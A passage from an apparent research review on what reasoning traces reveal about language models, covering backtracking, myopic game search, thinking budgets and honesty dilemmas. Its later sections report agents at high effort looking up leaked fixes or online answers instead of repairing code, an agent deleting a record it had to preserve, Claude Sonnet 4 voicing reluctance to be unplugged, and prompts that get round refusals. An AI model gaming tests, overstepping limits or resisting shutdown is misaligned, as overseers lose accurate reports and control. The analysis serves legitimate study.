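To test whether the behaviours made the difference, the researchers first trained Llama on example traces that contained them, then repeated the reward training. Llama now did as well as Qwen, even when all the example traces ended in wrong answers. When the examples were just as long but contained only placeholder tokens, Llama stayed at 30–35%. This suggests that the behaviours helped, rather than the extra length or the correct solutions. During reward training, the model that had seen all four behaviours began to verify and backtrack more, and to set subgoals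 and work backwards less.

This is good evidence about learning in small models, mostly on one puzzle. It doesn't show that a particular backtrack in a fully trained model corrects an answer. The labels can also miss behaviour the model doesn't put into words. Late in its training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one solution after another until one worked. It was still checking in some sense, but a count of verification statements would have fallen.

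### Leaving a good approach and returning to an old one

Models can backtrack too early, which Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) call underthinking in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*. They studied traces from two open-weight reasoning models, QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1, and had another model divide each trace into "thoughts", or stretches that pursue a single approach. That model looked for phrases such as "alternatively" and then judged whether the approach had really changed, because such phrases can be a habit of style. On average, wrong responses had 225% more tokens than right ones and 418% more switches between thoughts.

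Hard problems could produce both the switching and the errors. A model that switches often may be dropping good ideas, or it may never have had one. To separate these cases, Wang and colleagues gave two further models each thought together with the correct answer, and asked whether the thought could lead there. They then defined an underthinking score for wrong responses:

score = 1 − (tokens up to the end of the first correct thought) / (all tokens in the response).

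One response of 7,681 tokens had a workable idea in its first 411, so it scores 1 − 411/7,681, or about 0.95. A response with no workable idea scores 0. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, QwQ averaged 0.65 and R1 averaged 0.37.

Wang and colleagues also report that over 70% of wrong responses contained at least one correct thought. Judging errors could have inflated that figure. In a validation test, the judges accepted 10 of 55 incorrect thoughts, or about 18%. If such errors are independent, a response with ten incorrect thoughts has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.818¹⁰) of containing at least one that the judges call correct.

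The researchers got better evidence from an intervention, in which they lowered the odds of switching words like "alternatively" to about a twentieth of their usual value during the first 600 tokens of each thought. QwQ's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 38.3% to 44.1%, averaged over 32 attempts per problem. It rose by only 1.5 points on graduate-level science questions and 0.6 points on a set of hard mathematics problems. DeepSeek-R1's use of switching words fell from 13.8 to 5.7 per response, but its accuracy on AIME rose only from 73.8% to 74.8%. Early switching therefore seems to cause some of QwQ's wrong answers, while most of R1's switches seem to do little harm. Telling R1 to finish each idea barely changed how often it switched, and its accuracy fell slightly.

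DeepSeek-R1 also tends to revisit its earlier reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025) found the same basic structure in most of the model's traces. R1 restates the problem, breaks it down and reaches a first answer, then reconsiders that answer in a number of "reconstruction cycles" before committing to a final one. GPT-4o labelled 400 traces from four types of task, and the researchers inspected the labels. R1 spent about as long restating the problem in every type of task, and the traces differed mainly in how long it spent on reconstruction.

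Some cycles try a new approach to the problem. Others return to one the model has already examined, which the researchers call rumination. In one problem from their study, R1 had to count the ways to seat eight people around a table if three of them, Pierre, Rosa and Thomas, must sit together. R1 soon found the right answer, 720, by treating the three as a block. It then fixed Pierre's seat, put the other two on either side of him and got 240. That count leaves out the arrangements with Rosa or Thomas in the middle, and including them gives 3 × 240 = 720. R1 didn't work this out. It got 240 again in its thirteenth cycle and 480 in its twentieth.

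Marjanović and colleagues measure rumination by how often five-word sequences recur and how varied the vocabulary is. By both measures, harder mathematics problems produced more rumination, although across the four task types the longest traces were not necessarily the most repetitive. They argue that R1 is not really monitoring its own confidence, since it keeps rechecking points it has just declared settled. It is unclear how far this applies to reasoning models in general. In a preliminary comparison, Qwen3's traces had a similar structure to R1's, but those of gpt-oss were very different. R1's developers had also deliberately given it a conversational style.

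The two studies may partly describe the same passages. If R1 returns from a new approach to an old one, that passage can count as a switch under Wang's method and as rumination under Marjanović's. But the remedies differ, since a model that leaves good ideas too early should persist with them, while one that is ruminating should stop.

### Whether a written change of mind corrects an error

People often cite passages where a model writes "wait", changes its approach and gets the right answer as moments of insight. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) examined whether such changes usually help. They trained three small models with GRPO, the method used for DeepSeek-R1, and collected more than a million traces from copies saved during training. The tasks were mathematics problems, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle about freeing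 a car from a crowded grid. GPT-4o judged whether each trace contained a "shift", in which the model abandoned one strategy for another. Its judgements on the mathematics traces agreed well with those of human annotators.

Shifts were rare in mathematics, and the traces that contained them were much less accurate:

| Model | Traces with a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
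| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.7% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5% | 28.2% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 5.0% | 28.2% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4o (not trained by the researchers) | 2.5% | 33.8% | 65.8% |

These gaps overstate the harm of changing strategy, because models are more likely to do it on problems they find hard. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro adjusted for the problem, the gap for the smallest model shrank from 18 percentage points to about 8. The remaining gap still doesn't measure the effect of the shift itself, because a model may change strategy after it has already gone wrong, and it might have done worse by carrying on. But the results show that a written change of mind is more often a sign of trouble than of success.

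The other two domains add little. On crosswords, traces with shifts were correct 20.1% of the time, against 9.6% for traces without, but the difference was no longer statistically clear after adjusting for the clue. On Rush Hour, the smallest model shifted in 14% of its traces and solved almost none of the puzzles either way. Rush Hour therefore distorts the study's headline comparison of 2.6% accuracy with a shift and 16.4% without, because the comparison pools the three domains and about 83% of the traces with shifts come from Rush Hour.

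The researchers also tried to prompt a change of mind by querying a model again after it had answered, adding the words "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." The smallest model's accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. About 50,600 wrong answers became right and 23,500 right answers became wrong. The gain was larger where the model's first response had been more uncertain, as measured by how evenly it spread probability over possible next tokens. Crossword accuracy rose by less than half a percentage point. Prompting a model to reconsider can therefore help even if spontaneous shifts don't, although accuracy alone doesn't show whether the models changed strategy or just worked more carefully.

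How often shifts in approach appear depends heavily on how they are defined. Wang and colleagues counted nearly 14 switching words per response when DeepSeek-R1 worked on AIME problems. With easier problems and a stricter definition, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found shifts in at most 0.25% of R1's traces in one analysis and about 5% in another, so the exact rate is uncertain. Their method relies on visible cues and would miss a change of approach that was not stated in the trace.

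### Extracting search trees from a board game

Labels such as "backtracking" describe the style of a search but not how far ahead it goes. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, measured search depth in four-in-a-row. Two players take turns placing pieces anywhere on a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four in a line wins. The game is less common online than chess, so a language model is less likely to have memorized good moves. Researchers also have an established model of how people plan in it.

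Chen and colleagues ran a tournament with 27 models, counting different effort levels of the same model as separate entrants. Each pair played four games, 1,404 in all. Thirteen entrants, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, provided only summaries of their reasoning, so the researchers limited the rest of the study to the other 14, which produced 9,696 complete traces.

They used GPT-5 to turn each trace into a search tree, instructing it to include only moves explicitly proposed in the trace. Suppose a model playing White writes that it could play in the centre or the corner, and that Black might answer the centre move on the left or the right. The tree then has two first moves, with two replies under the centre move. Its breadth is two, the number of first moves considered. Its depth is also two, because the longest line contains one move by each player.

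Models with larger trees tended to win more games. The tournament also included GPT-OSS-120B at both medium and high effort, which comes close to an experiment on thinking time because the parameters were identical. The high-effort version produced larger trees and won more often. Chen and colleagues take this as causal evidence that more search improves play, though strictly it shows only the effect of the effort setting in one model.

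The trees were shallow, with an average depth across the models of 1.78 moves, counting both players' moves, and a range of 1.00 to 3.48. Earlier research by van Opheusden and colleagues inferred a depth of 4 to 6 moves for human players, increasing with expertise. The human figure comes from a mathematical model fitted to people's moves, because nobody could see their search trees, while the figure for language models covers only what they wrote.

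Chen and colleagues used a regression to predict each model's win rate from its breadth and depth together. Breadth was a clear predictor (coefficient 0.075, p = 0.0025), but depth was not (coefficient −0.015, p = 0.82). The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real relationship. The finding is consistent with models benefiting from considering more options without looking further ahead. But it rests on only 14 entrants, and those that searched more broadly also tended to search more deeply, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The win rates come from games against other language models, and depth might matter more against a stronger opponent.

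### Which rule predicts the chosen move

The trees also allow a more direct test. If a model uses the later moves it writes down, those moves should help predict which first move it plays.

Chen and colleagues began with a formula that gives any board position a value. The value is higher for pieces near the centre and for lines of two, three or four that the opponent hasn't blocked, and they set the weight of each feature to fit the moves of the language model being studied. They then compared several rules for using these values to choose a move.

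Suppose that a model considers moves A and B, and writes two possible replies to each. All values are from the model's point of view:

| | Move A | Move B |
|---|---|---|
| Value right after the move | 5 | 3 |
| Values after the opponent's possible replies | 1 and 4 | 3 and 6 |

The *myopic* rule uses only the first row. A is worth 5 and B is worth 3, so it favours A.

The *full-tree* rule works back from the end of each line, assuming that each player chooses their own best move. The opponent would answer A with the reply worth 1 and B with the reply worth 3, so this rule favours B. In deeper trees, it takes the lowest value on the opponent's turns and the highest on the model's.

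The *discount* rule combines the two. A number γ between 0 and 1 sets how much weight the later moves receive:

value = (1 − γ) × value now + γ × value after the best reply for the opponent.

This gives 5(1 − γ) + 1γ = 5 − 4γ for A and 3 for B at every γ. The rule favours A if γ is below 0.5 and B if γ is above 0.5. It is the same as the myopic rule at γ = 0 and the full-tree rule at γ = 1.

Each rule turns the values into probabilities by raising e, about 2.718, to the power of each value and dividing each result by their total. In this example, the myopic rule gives A a probability of e⁵ / (e⁵ + e³), or 88%, and the full-tree rule gives it e¹ / (e¹ + e³), or 12%. If the model plays A, that is evidence for the myopic rule. The researchers repeated this comparison over thousands of turns for the 13 entrants with enough usable trees.

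The myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule for every model. On turns where only one of the two rules predicted the actual move, the myopic rule was correct 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. The best value of γ was close to zero for every model. In the earlier research on people, a rule that used the tree predicted moves better than the myopic rule.

The trees were still informative, since a fourth rule that ignored them and scored every legal move did worse than the rules that used them. The list of first moves was especially useful for models that considered only a few, because it had already excluded most legal moves.

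To check whether their formula for valuing positions had favoured the myopic rule, the researchers replaced it with a more general one that counts every possible mix of pieces in each line of four squares. The myopic rule still fitted better for all 13 entrants, but the best value of γ was no longer zero for three of them. It was 0.21 for GPT-OSS-120B at high effort, 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort. For at least these three, the claim that later moves play no part is too strong.

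"Myopic" sounds more short-sighted than it is under this method, because the value of a position right after a move already reflects the opponent's threats, such as an open line of three. A model can therefore block a threat without looking ahead to the move that would complete it. Models that gave more weight to such threats won more often.

The trees are also uneven, which may put the full-tree rule at a disadvantage. A sample of 140 human-annotated traces contained 800 first moves but only 186 replies to them, so at least three-quarters of the first moves had no written reply. The full-tree rule scores a move with replies by the worst of those replies, and a move without replies by its immediate value. It can therefore lower the scores of the moves the model examined most closely, which may well be the ones it is most likely to play.

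### Deleting paragraphs from the trace

A rule can predict a model's moves without describing how the model chooses them. Chen and colleagues therefore edited the traces of three models and had each model choose again. Claude Opus 4.7 first labelled every paragraph with the first move it discussed and the number of moves ahead it covered. The researchers then deleted certain paragraphs, marked the reasoning as finished and allowed only a short answer, so that the model being tested could not redo the analysis.

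The researchers always deleted the paragraphs that announced the final decision, so that the model couldn't copy the answer from them. Deleting only these paragraphs changed the move in at most 2.1% of turns. They then deleted the whole branch, meaning everything about one of the first moves, and restored parts of it. The table gives the share of turns in which each model changed its move.

| What was missing from the branch | Branch of the chosen move | Largest other branch |
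|---|---|---|
| Everything | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| Everything except paragraphs about the first move alone | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| The same, with paragraphs about the opponent's replies also restored | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

The first row shows that the trace affects the models' moves, since deleting the branch should have made little difference if they had settled on their moves before writing anything. But in 40% to 68% of turns they chose the same move without the branch, so the board and the rest of the trace were often enough to lead them to it.

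The second row is the main evidence for myopia. When the researchers restored only the paragraphs about the first move, the models nearly always returned to their original choice. Restoring the paragraphs about replies as well made hardly any difference. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models write out later moves but do not act on them.

This result may also arise because the conclusions of the deleted analysis survive elsewhere in the trace. Suppose a model works out that the opponent has no good answer to a move in the centre, and then writes "so the centre looks strong". That sentence mentions only the first move, so the researchers would restore it, and with it the conclusion of the deleted analysis. The deletions show that removing the deeper paragraphs rarely changes the final choice if the rest of the trace is present. They don't show that those paragraphs had no influence on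 what the model wrote next. Testing that would require deleting a look-ahead passage as soon as it appears and letting the model continue reasoning from there.

### How far the four-in-a-row result extends

The use of an AI extractor is probably the least serious of the study's weaknesses. GPT-5 found the same depth as the human annotator in 98.6% of the 140 annotated traces and exactly the same tree in 75%, and most of the differences were small. It missed more moves at greater depths, recovering 97% of first moves and 84% of fourth moves. But it also added wrong moves at a similar rate, so it didn't make the trees look systematically shallower. These errors are much too small to explain the gap between 1.78 moves and the human figure.

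The choice of models limits the conclusions more. The analysis covers no model from OpenAI's GPT-5 series, Anthropic or Google, because their full traces were not available. Thirteen of the 14 models are open-weight, and the other, Qwen3-Max, has unpublished parameters but readable traces. All 14 are older than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rivalled the classical planners in the tests by Corrêa and colleagues.

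All the evidence also comes from a single small game, where spotting threats on the board may be enough to beat most other language models. Long valid plans in other domains don't contradict the finding, since a model can often produce them by repeating a simple procedure. A better test would use positions where the move that looks best leads to a forced loss several moves later, so only a player that looks ahead would avoid it.

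Relying on shallow search may be sensible for these models. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model may track the board less reliably with each move it imagines. If so, it plays better when it gives little weight to positions many moves ahead, and training it to trust its deeper analysis would make it play worse unless its tracking also improved.

Finally, the trees contain only what the models wrote, so the average of 1.78 moves measures only the depth of their written search. Their total search could be deeper, but evidence of that would have to come from their activations.

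## The same model with more or less thinking

Researchers run the same model on the same tasks with different thinking budgets, because a trace doesn't show what the model would have done if it had written a longer or shorter one. In the four-in-a-row tournament, for example, GPT-OSS-120B won more games at high effort than at medium effort. Similar experiments now cover riddles, agent tasks, cognitive biases and moral dilemmas, but their results are much less uniform.

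### Requested and used budgets

A higher budget doesn't always make a model think for longer. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, set four reasoning models a limit of 0, 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 thinking tokens and recorded how many they used on average:

| Limit | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 (thinking version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
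| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

Claude stayed within its limit but never came close to the larger ones. GPT-5.1 thought for about the same length at all three positive limits, because the service that relayed the requests converts token limits into effort levels for OpenAI's models. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 can't switch their thinking off, and nothing enforced the limit on them. When the maximum was 1,024 tokens, 79% of R1's responses and 52% of Qwen3's exceeded it.

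GPT-5.1 did no more thinking at the higher setting, so an experimenter who looked only at the settings might wrongly conclude that eight times as much thinking made no difference.

### Tasks on which longer thinking lowers accuracy

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks where more thinking makes models less accurate. Accuracy on standard arithmetic tests stayed high at every reasoning length, so they built new tasks and ran nine reasoning models on them. They controlled the length with prompts that included a phrase such as "think harder" and a number of tokens or, for OpenAI's models, with the built-in effort levels. The reasoning traces grew with the requested budget, but not in proportion. The table shows the results for three of the models as their budgets rose.

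| Task | Claude Opus 4 | o3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, with distracting mathematics | Fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% | Flat | Flat |
| Counting, with distracting Python code | Fell from nearly 100% to about 80% | Rose | Flat |
| Predicting grades, no examples | Worse | Noisy | Worse |
| Predicting grades, with examples | Flat | Flat | Flat |
| Logic grid puzzles | Rose overall, with a dip | Noisy | Noisy |

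The counting questions are trivial. A prompt says that you have an apple and an orange, includes as many as five irrelevant probability statements or code snippets, and asks how many fruits you have. The answer is always two. In the traces, the models often considered the simple answer but then went back to the irrelevant material and tried to use all of it.

In a variant, the question resembled a famous paradox. One prompt gave the probability that two people in a room share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. Claude Opus 4 and R1 again did worse with larger budgets, and in their traces they often named the paradox and applied its usual solution. Adding distractors tended to raise accuracy, most clearly for o3. Gema and colleagues' explanation is that the distractors made the paradox harder to recognize, so the model was more likely to answer the question it was asked.

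The grades task uses real data on 500 students. The model gets each student's hours of study, sleep and exercise, along with a stress level, and predicts a grade between 0 and 10. Study hours are by far the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with the actual grades. Without thinking, Claude Opus 4 relied mostly on study hours. With larger thinking budgets, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, which sound relevant but predict little. This problem largely disappeared when the prompt included 8 or 16 students with their grades, which the model could check its assumptions against.

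Gema and colleagues' most dramatic figures come from a second comparison, in which they set no budget, collected five responses to each question and ranked them by length. On the mathematics version of the counting task with five distractors, R1's accuracy was 70% in its shortest responses and 30% in its longest. On the logic puzzles, all the models did worse in their longer responses. Like any sorting of runs by length, this comparison can't show that the extra length caused the lower accuracy. With controlled budgets, R1's accuracy on the counting task hardly changed. On the logic puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini improved with controlled budgets, and five of the other six models showed no clear trend. The study's text describes a pronounced decline for R1 in this setting too, but its summary of the results classes that trend as noisy.

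The evidence that models lose focus in long deductions is therefore much weaker than the evidence that extra thinking makes Claude models more distractible. The researchers designed the tasks to produce failures, so the results show that such failures exist, but not how common they are in ordinary use.

Another case in which more thinking appears to do harm may be partly due to a cap on response length. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on stories about what characters believe, including what they think other characters think. On the hardest of three test sets, o3's accuracy fell from 83.8% at the lowest effort to 69.3% at the highest, while it hardly changed on the other two. However, the researchers limited every response to 2,048 tokens wherever they could adjust the limit. That is roughly 8,000 characters of English, and R1's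 errors on the hardest set cluster at 8,000 to 10,000 characters. Many of the long, wrong responses may therefore have been cut off before giving an answer.

When Gong and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B's thinking after 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its accuracy was 70.6%, compared with 48.1% when it could continue thinking. They interpret this as a benefit of moderate thinking, but the higher accuracy could also have come from leaving the model enough tokens to answer.

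### Effort levels in agents

For agents, the effort level applies to every step of a task, so it can affect the number of actions as well as the length of the thinking. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared two effort levels in each of four models on agent tests that included web browsing, programming and customer service. Higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, test and agent software.

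The study's abstract says higher effort reduced accuracy "in the majority of runs", which is an overstatement because the 21 include ties. Even without ties, if effort made no difference and each comparison were a coin toss, higher effort would do worse in 21 or more of the 36 about one time in five. The result is good evidence that more effort didn't reliably help these agents, but not that it harmed them. The increase in effort was also modest. For the three Claude models, "high" meant 4,096 thinking tokens, compared with none.

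More recent tests mostly show gains, but their size varies widely. In *OccuBench* (2026), which simulates professional tasks, GPT-5.2 rose from 54.7% with no reasoning to 82.2% at its highest effort, while Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 70.2% at low effort to 73.8% at maximum. On the financial spreadsheets of *MBABench-2.0* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 86.9 points at low effort, 88.3 at high and 90.1 at maximum, with one attempt per task. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) reports that higher effort improved two agents on only some measures of quality, while token use and the length of the submitted code kept growing.

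An average gain can also hide losses on individual tasks. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, on two sets of exam-style questions and two agent tests. At higher effort, models often solved more tasks in total but failed some they had solved at lower effort. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from its second-highest setting to its highest on 89 terminal tasks, it solved five it had previously failed and failed eight it had previously solved.

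Chance alone can produce such losses, so they don't show that the extra effort made those tasks harder for the model. If an agent has an 80% chance of solving a task at either effort level and runs it once at each, it will succeed only at the lower level 16% of the time (0.8 × 0.2), and only at the higher level just as often. In a smaller test with four runs per task, Sun and colleagues found reversals at about the rate expected by chance.

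They also tried starting at the lowest effort and moving up only after a check had found the answer wrong. This matched or beat the highest setting on every test, as expected, because the procedure ends with a run at the highest setting if everything else fails. Its main advantage is that it can save money, since among tasks that a model solved at every level, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. Turning reasoning off sometimes raised the cost too. On these tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna cost more than four times as much without reasoning as at low effort, and made 21.5 calls per task instead of 5.4. It seems to have made up for the missing thinking by taking more actions.

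The clearest change in the study is in how the agents reached their answers. The original version of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, left the official fix in each project's history, where an agent could find it. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at its highest setting. Longer runs, which offer more chances to find the fix, probably don't explain the whole increase. On the tasks the model solved at every effort level, its average run grew from 14.7 calls to 28.4. If the chance of reading the fix were the same at every call, the rate would have risen from 15.9% to only about 28%.

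Sun and colleagues then removed the history and restricted internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol still tried to look up answers online in 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at the highest, and its success rate at the highest setting fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. All eight models solved fewer tasks at their highest setting in this version than in the original. Higher effort had therefore made the model more likely to look for an existing answer, and the original scores overstated its skill at repairing software.

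Agents at higher effort also checked their work more. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents which took explicit steps to verify a result were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed, but those agents may already have had something worth checking. In tests by Sun and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 made 6.6 checks per terminal task at its lowest effort and 12.3 at its highest, on tasks it solved both times. On tasks it failed both times, the count rose from 4.3 to 5.5. Because the outcome of these tasks didn't change, they can't show whether more checking turned failures into successes on others. Some runs failed despite more checking. In a task to remove sensitive information from a project, GLM-5.2 checked more at maximum effort but also rewrote the project's history, deleting a record it was supposed to preserve. Its run at lower effort passed.

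### Biases in judgement

Kraishan recorded thinking lengths in an experiment on cognitive biases. In people, slow, deliberate thought supposedly corrects errors such as anchoring, where an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards itself. If reasoning traces work similarly, longer ones should reduce such errors.

The experiment used 30 management scenarios, five for each of six biases. Each scenario had a neutral version and one with a manipulation, such as an irrelevant number, that should not affect the decision. The models chose from a numbered scale of options, ten times per version. The bias score is

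s = k × (average choice with the manipulation − average choice without it) / (number of options − 1),

where k is 1 or −1, set so that a positive score means a shift in the direction typical of people. On an 11-point scale, a shift from 5.0 to 6.6 towards the anchor gives 1.6/10 = 0.16, which is about the average that Kraishan found for anchoring. The other biases mostly ran the opposite way from people's, though only the reversal of the framing effect was statistically reliable.

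No model became reliably less biased as it thought longer. The best evidence comes from Claude Haiku 4.5, because its thinking actually ranged from nothing to several hundred tokens. The size of its bias rose by an estimated 0.003 with each doubling in length, which is indistinguishable from zero. The models' average biases were around 0.25 to 0.30, and the reported statistics make a reduction of more than about 0.03 over Haiku's whole range unlikely. This rules out fairly well a large benefit from a few hundred tokens of thinking for this model, but not a benefit from several thousand.

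An instruction to repeat every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring in all five scenarios. Kraishan contrasts this with longer thinking, which had no effect, but the average reduction was only about a tenth of the anchoring effect and was not quite statistically significant.

### Answers about being switched off

More thinking might also change which option a model prefers when there is no correct answer. Gema and colleagues tested this with 15 sets of safety-related questions. One set is about survival and includes questions such as whether the model is okay with being unplugged because its developers have built a better assistant. As its thinking budget rose, Claude Sonnet 4 went from choosing the accepting answer 60% of the time to 47%. In the same comparison, o3 rose from 72% to 76% and DeepSeek-R1 stayed at about 71–72%.

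Without thinking, Claude Sonnet 4 usually wrote that it has no feelings about its own continuation. With a thinking budget of 16,384 tokens, it often wrote that it was reluctant to stop, while doubting whether that reluctance was real. The shift is large, but the model's answers about its feelings may be weak evidence of what it would do as an agent facing shutdown. Gema and colleagues also chose this set for closer analysis because its trend was clear. Most of the other sets were flat or noisy, and with 15 sets and nine models, a few clear trends could appear by chance.

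### Honesty at a price

*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) found that deliberation made models more honest. The researchers wrote dilemmas in which the user loses something by being honest. In one, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis, and the user can either credit the teammate or say nothing. Telling the truth costs the user a raise of $1,000 to $100,000, depending on the version. The researchers also added losses for honesty to an existing set of everyday dilemmas.

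In one condition, the model answered immediately, and the researchers recorded the probability of each of the two options. In the others, it first deliberated for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences, or for as long as it liked. The main tests used six open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, in versions not specially trained for extended reasoning.

The models favoured the honest option in about 80% of cases when they answered immediately, and less often when honesty meant giving up more. Reasoning first made them more likely to choose it, and longer reasoning generally increased the effect. People tend to do the opposite and become more honest under time pressure. Reasoning also made Gemini 3 Flash, the one leading commercial reasoning model in the study, more honest, but whether its effort was set to low, medium or high made a negligible difference.

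"Honesty" here means recommending the honest option to a user. Yuan and colleagues note that this doesn't measure what a model would itself do under pressure. A model that gives honest advice might still conceal its own mistake.

They then asked whether the arguments in the trace explain the decision. They took traces from Gemma 3 27B, half ending in a recommendation to be honest and half in a recommendation to deceive, and cut each one off before it revealed the decision, leaving about 1,000 words on average. Gemini 3 Flash read the shortened traces and predicted how each would end. It was right about 97% of the time for traces that ended in honesty, but only about 53% of the time for those that ended in deception.

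Yuan and colleagues' description of the second figure as no better than chance is misleading, because a reader who was only guessing could not also have been right about 97% of the honest traces. In a sample of 100 traces of each kind, Gemini would predict deception for 53 deceptive traces and 3 honest ones, so its predictions of deception would be right about 95% of the time. It would predict honesty for 97 honest traces and 47 deceptive ones, so its predictions of honesty would be right only about 67% of the time. About half of the deceptive recommendations were therefore easy to predict, and the other half followed traces that looked as if they would end honestly.

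### Are deceptive answers unstable?

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the arguments alone can't explain why deliberation increases honesty. They propose that honest answers occupy broad, stable regions of a model's internal states and deceptive answers occupy narrow ones. Any long stretch of deliberation would shift the model's internal state, and would be more likely to move it out of a deceptive region than an honest one.

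The researchers support this with three tests: rewording the dilemmas, having the models write several new traces for the same dilemma, and adding random noise to the models' internal activations. In each test, deceptive recommendations became honest more often than honest ones became deceptive.

At least the test with new traces would come out this way without any such landscape. Suppose that 80% of a model's answers are honest, and that the researchers draw two traces for every dilemma. Because the order of the two draws is arbitrary, "honest, then deceptive" must be as common as "deceptive, then honest". If each makes up 8% of all pairs, the rates of change are

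- honest answers that become deceptive: 8/80 = 10%
- deceptive answers that become honest: 8/20 = 40%.

The rarer answer always looks less stable. Rewording has the same problem if the original wording is one of many possible wordings. Noise probably has a similar problem, since it also makes the model write a different trace.

Two other tests are more informative. In the first, the researchers asked for an answer after every sentence of a trace, using equal numbers of traces that moved towards honesty and towards deception. Stretches with an honest answer lasted longer, even in traces that ended in deception. In the second, they took the internal states just before the answer in two traces with the same recommendation. They then moved gradually from one state to the other and checked whether the model kept giving that answer. Gemma 3 12B did so for all 192 honest pairs but only 161 of 192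 deceptive ones. Qwen3 4B did so for every pair. After the researchers added noise, Qwen kept its answer for 172 honest pairs and 164 deceptive ones, a difference small enough to be chance.

These results make it plausible that deceptive answers are less stable in some models, but not that this instability is why deliberation makes models more honest. Yuan and colleagues report that models can become more honest when asked to reason, even before they write anything. This is consistent with the landscape account, but also with a simpler one in which the model takes the request as a sign that the question deserves care. A more direct test would have the model write the same number of sentences about something unrelated before answering. If movement through the landscape is enough to increase honesty, honesty should rise in this test too.

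### Stated values and what the model advises

Deliberation looks less beneficial on a different measure. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) compared the values that models claim to hold with those in their advice. For each request for advice, a model first stated whether the answer should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of ten basic values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. It then wrote one reply immediately ("fast") and another after four prescribed steps of reasoning ("slow"). Another language model judged which values each reply promoted. The agreement score averages accuracy across the three labels, weighting rare and common labels equally, and random labels would score about 0.30.

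| Model | Fast reply | Slow reply |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |

Three of the four models lost roughly a quarter to a third of their margin over random labels. The researchers call this pseudo-deliberation, meaning reasoning that looks principled but doesn't align the model's actions with its values. In GPT-4o, values such as power and achievement often appeared in the reasoning but not in the reply.

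That omission isn't necessarily a failure. Someone who weighs a user's ambition against a friend's welfare and decides for the friend has considered achievement and rejected it. The score also treats an unmentioned value as neutral, so a reply that concentrates on the most important value can score worse than one that touches on many. The statement of values was also a quick answer, so if reflection changes a model's view of what matters in a situation, its slow reply will agree less with that statement, whether or not the advice is better.

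### Accuracy under disturbance

The word "alignment" has yet another meaning in Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?*. Their main experiment gave models mathematics and logic problems, first in the original form and then in a disturbed form with the same correct answers. If A is the accuracy on the original problems and A′ the accuracy on the disturbed ones, the alignment loss rate is

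(A − A′) / A × 100%.

Without reasoning, Qwen3-14B solved 31.7% of one set of competition problems and 28.8% of the disturbed versions, a relative drop of about 9%. With up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning, it solved 49.2% and 32.9%, a relative drop of about 33%. The drop also grew with the reasoning budget in other models, but it stayed at or below about 5% in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.3% in GLM-4.6.

These figures measure robustness in solving problems, not values. They also don't show that reasoning made the models worse, since Qwen3-14B and every other model in these tests solved more of the disturbed problems with reasoning than without it. With reasoning, Qwen3-14B lost a larger share of its correct answers because it started with more of them, probably including many on problems it could only just solve.

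A separate test is closer to the usual meaning of alignment. Qwen3-8B and GLM-4.6 refused nearly all plainly worded harmful requests with or without reasoning. But both models refused less often with reasoning when Wu and colleagues used prompts designed to get around the refusals. This is a real drawback of reasoning, but it is different from a general decline in a model's values as it thinks.

### Why the studies disagree

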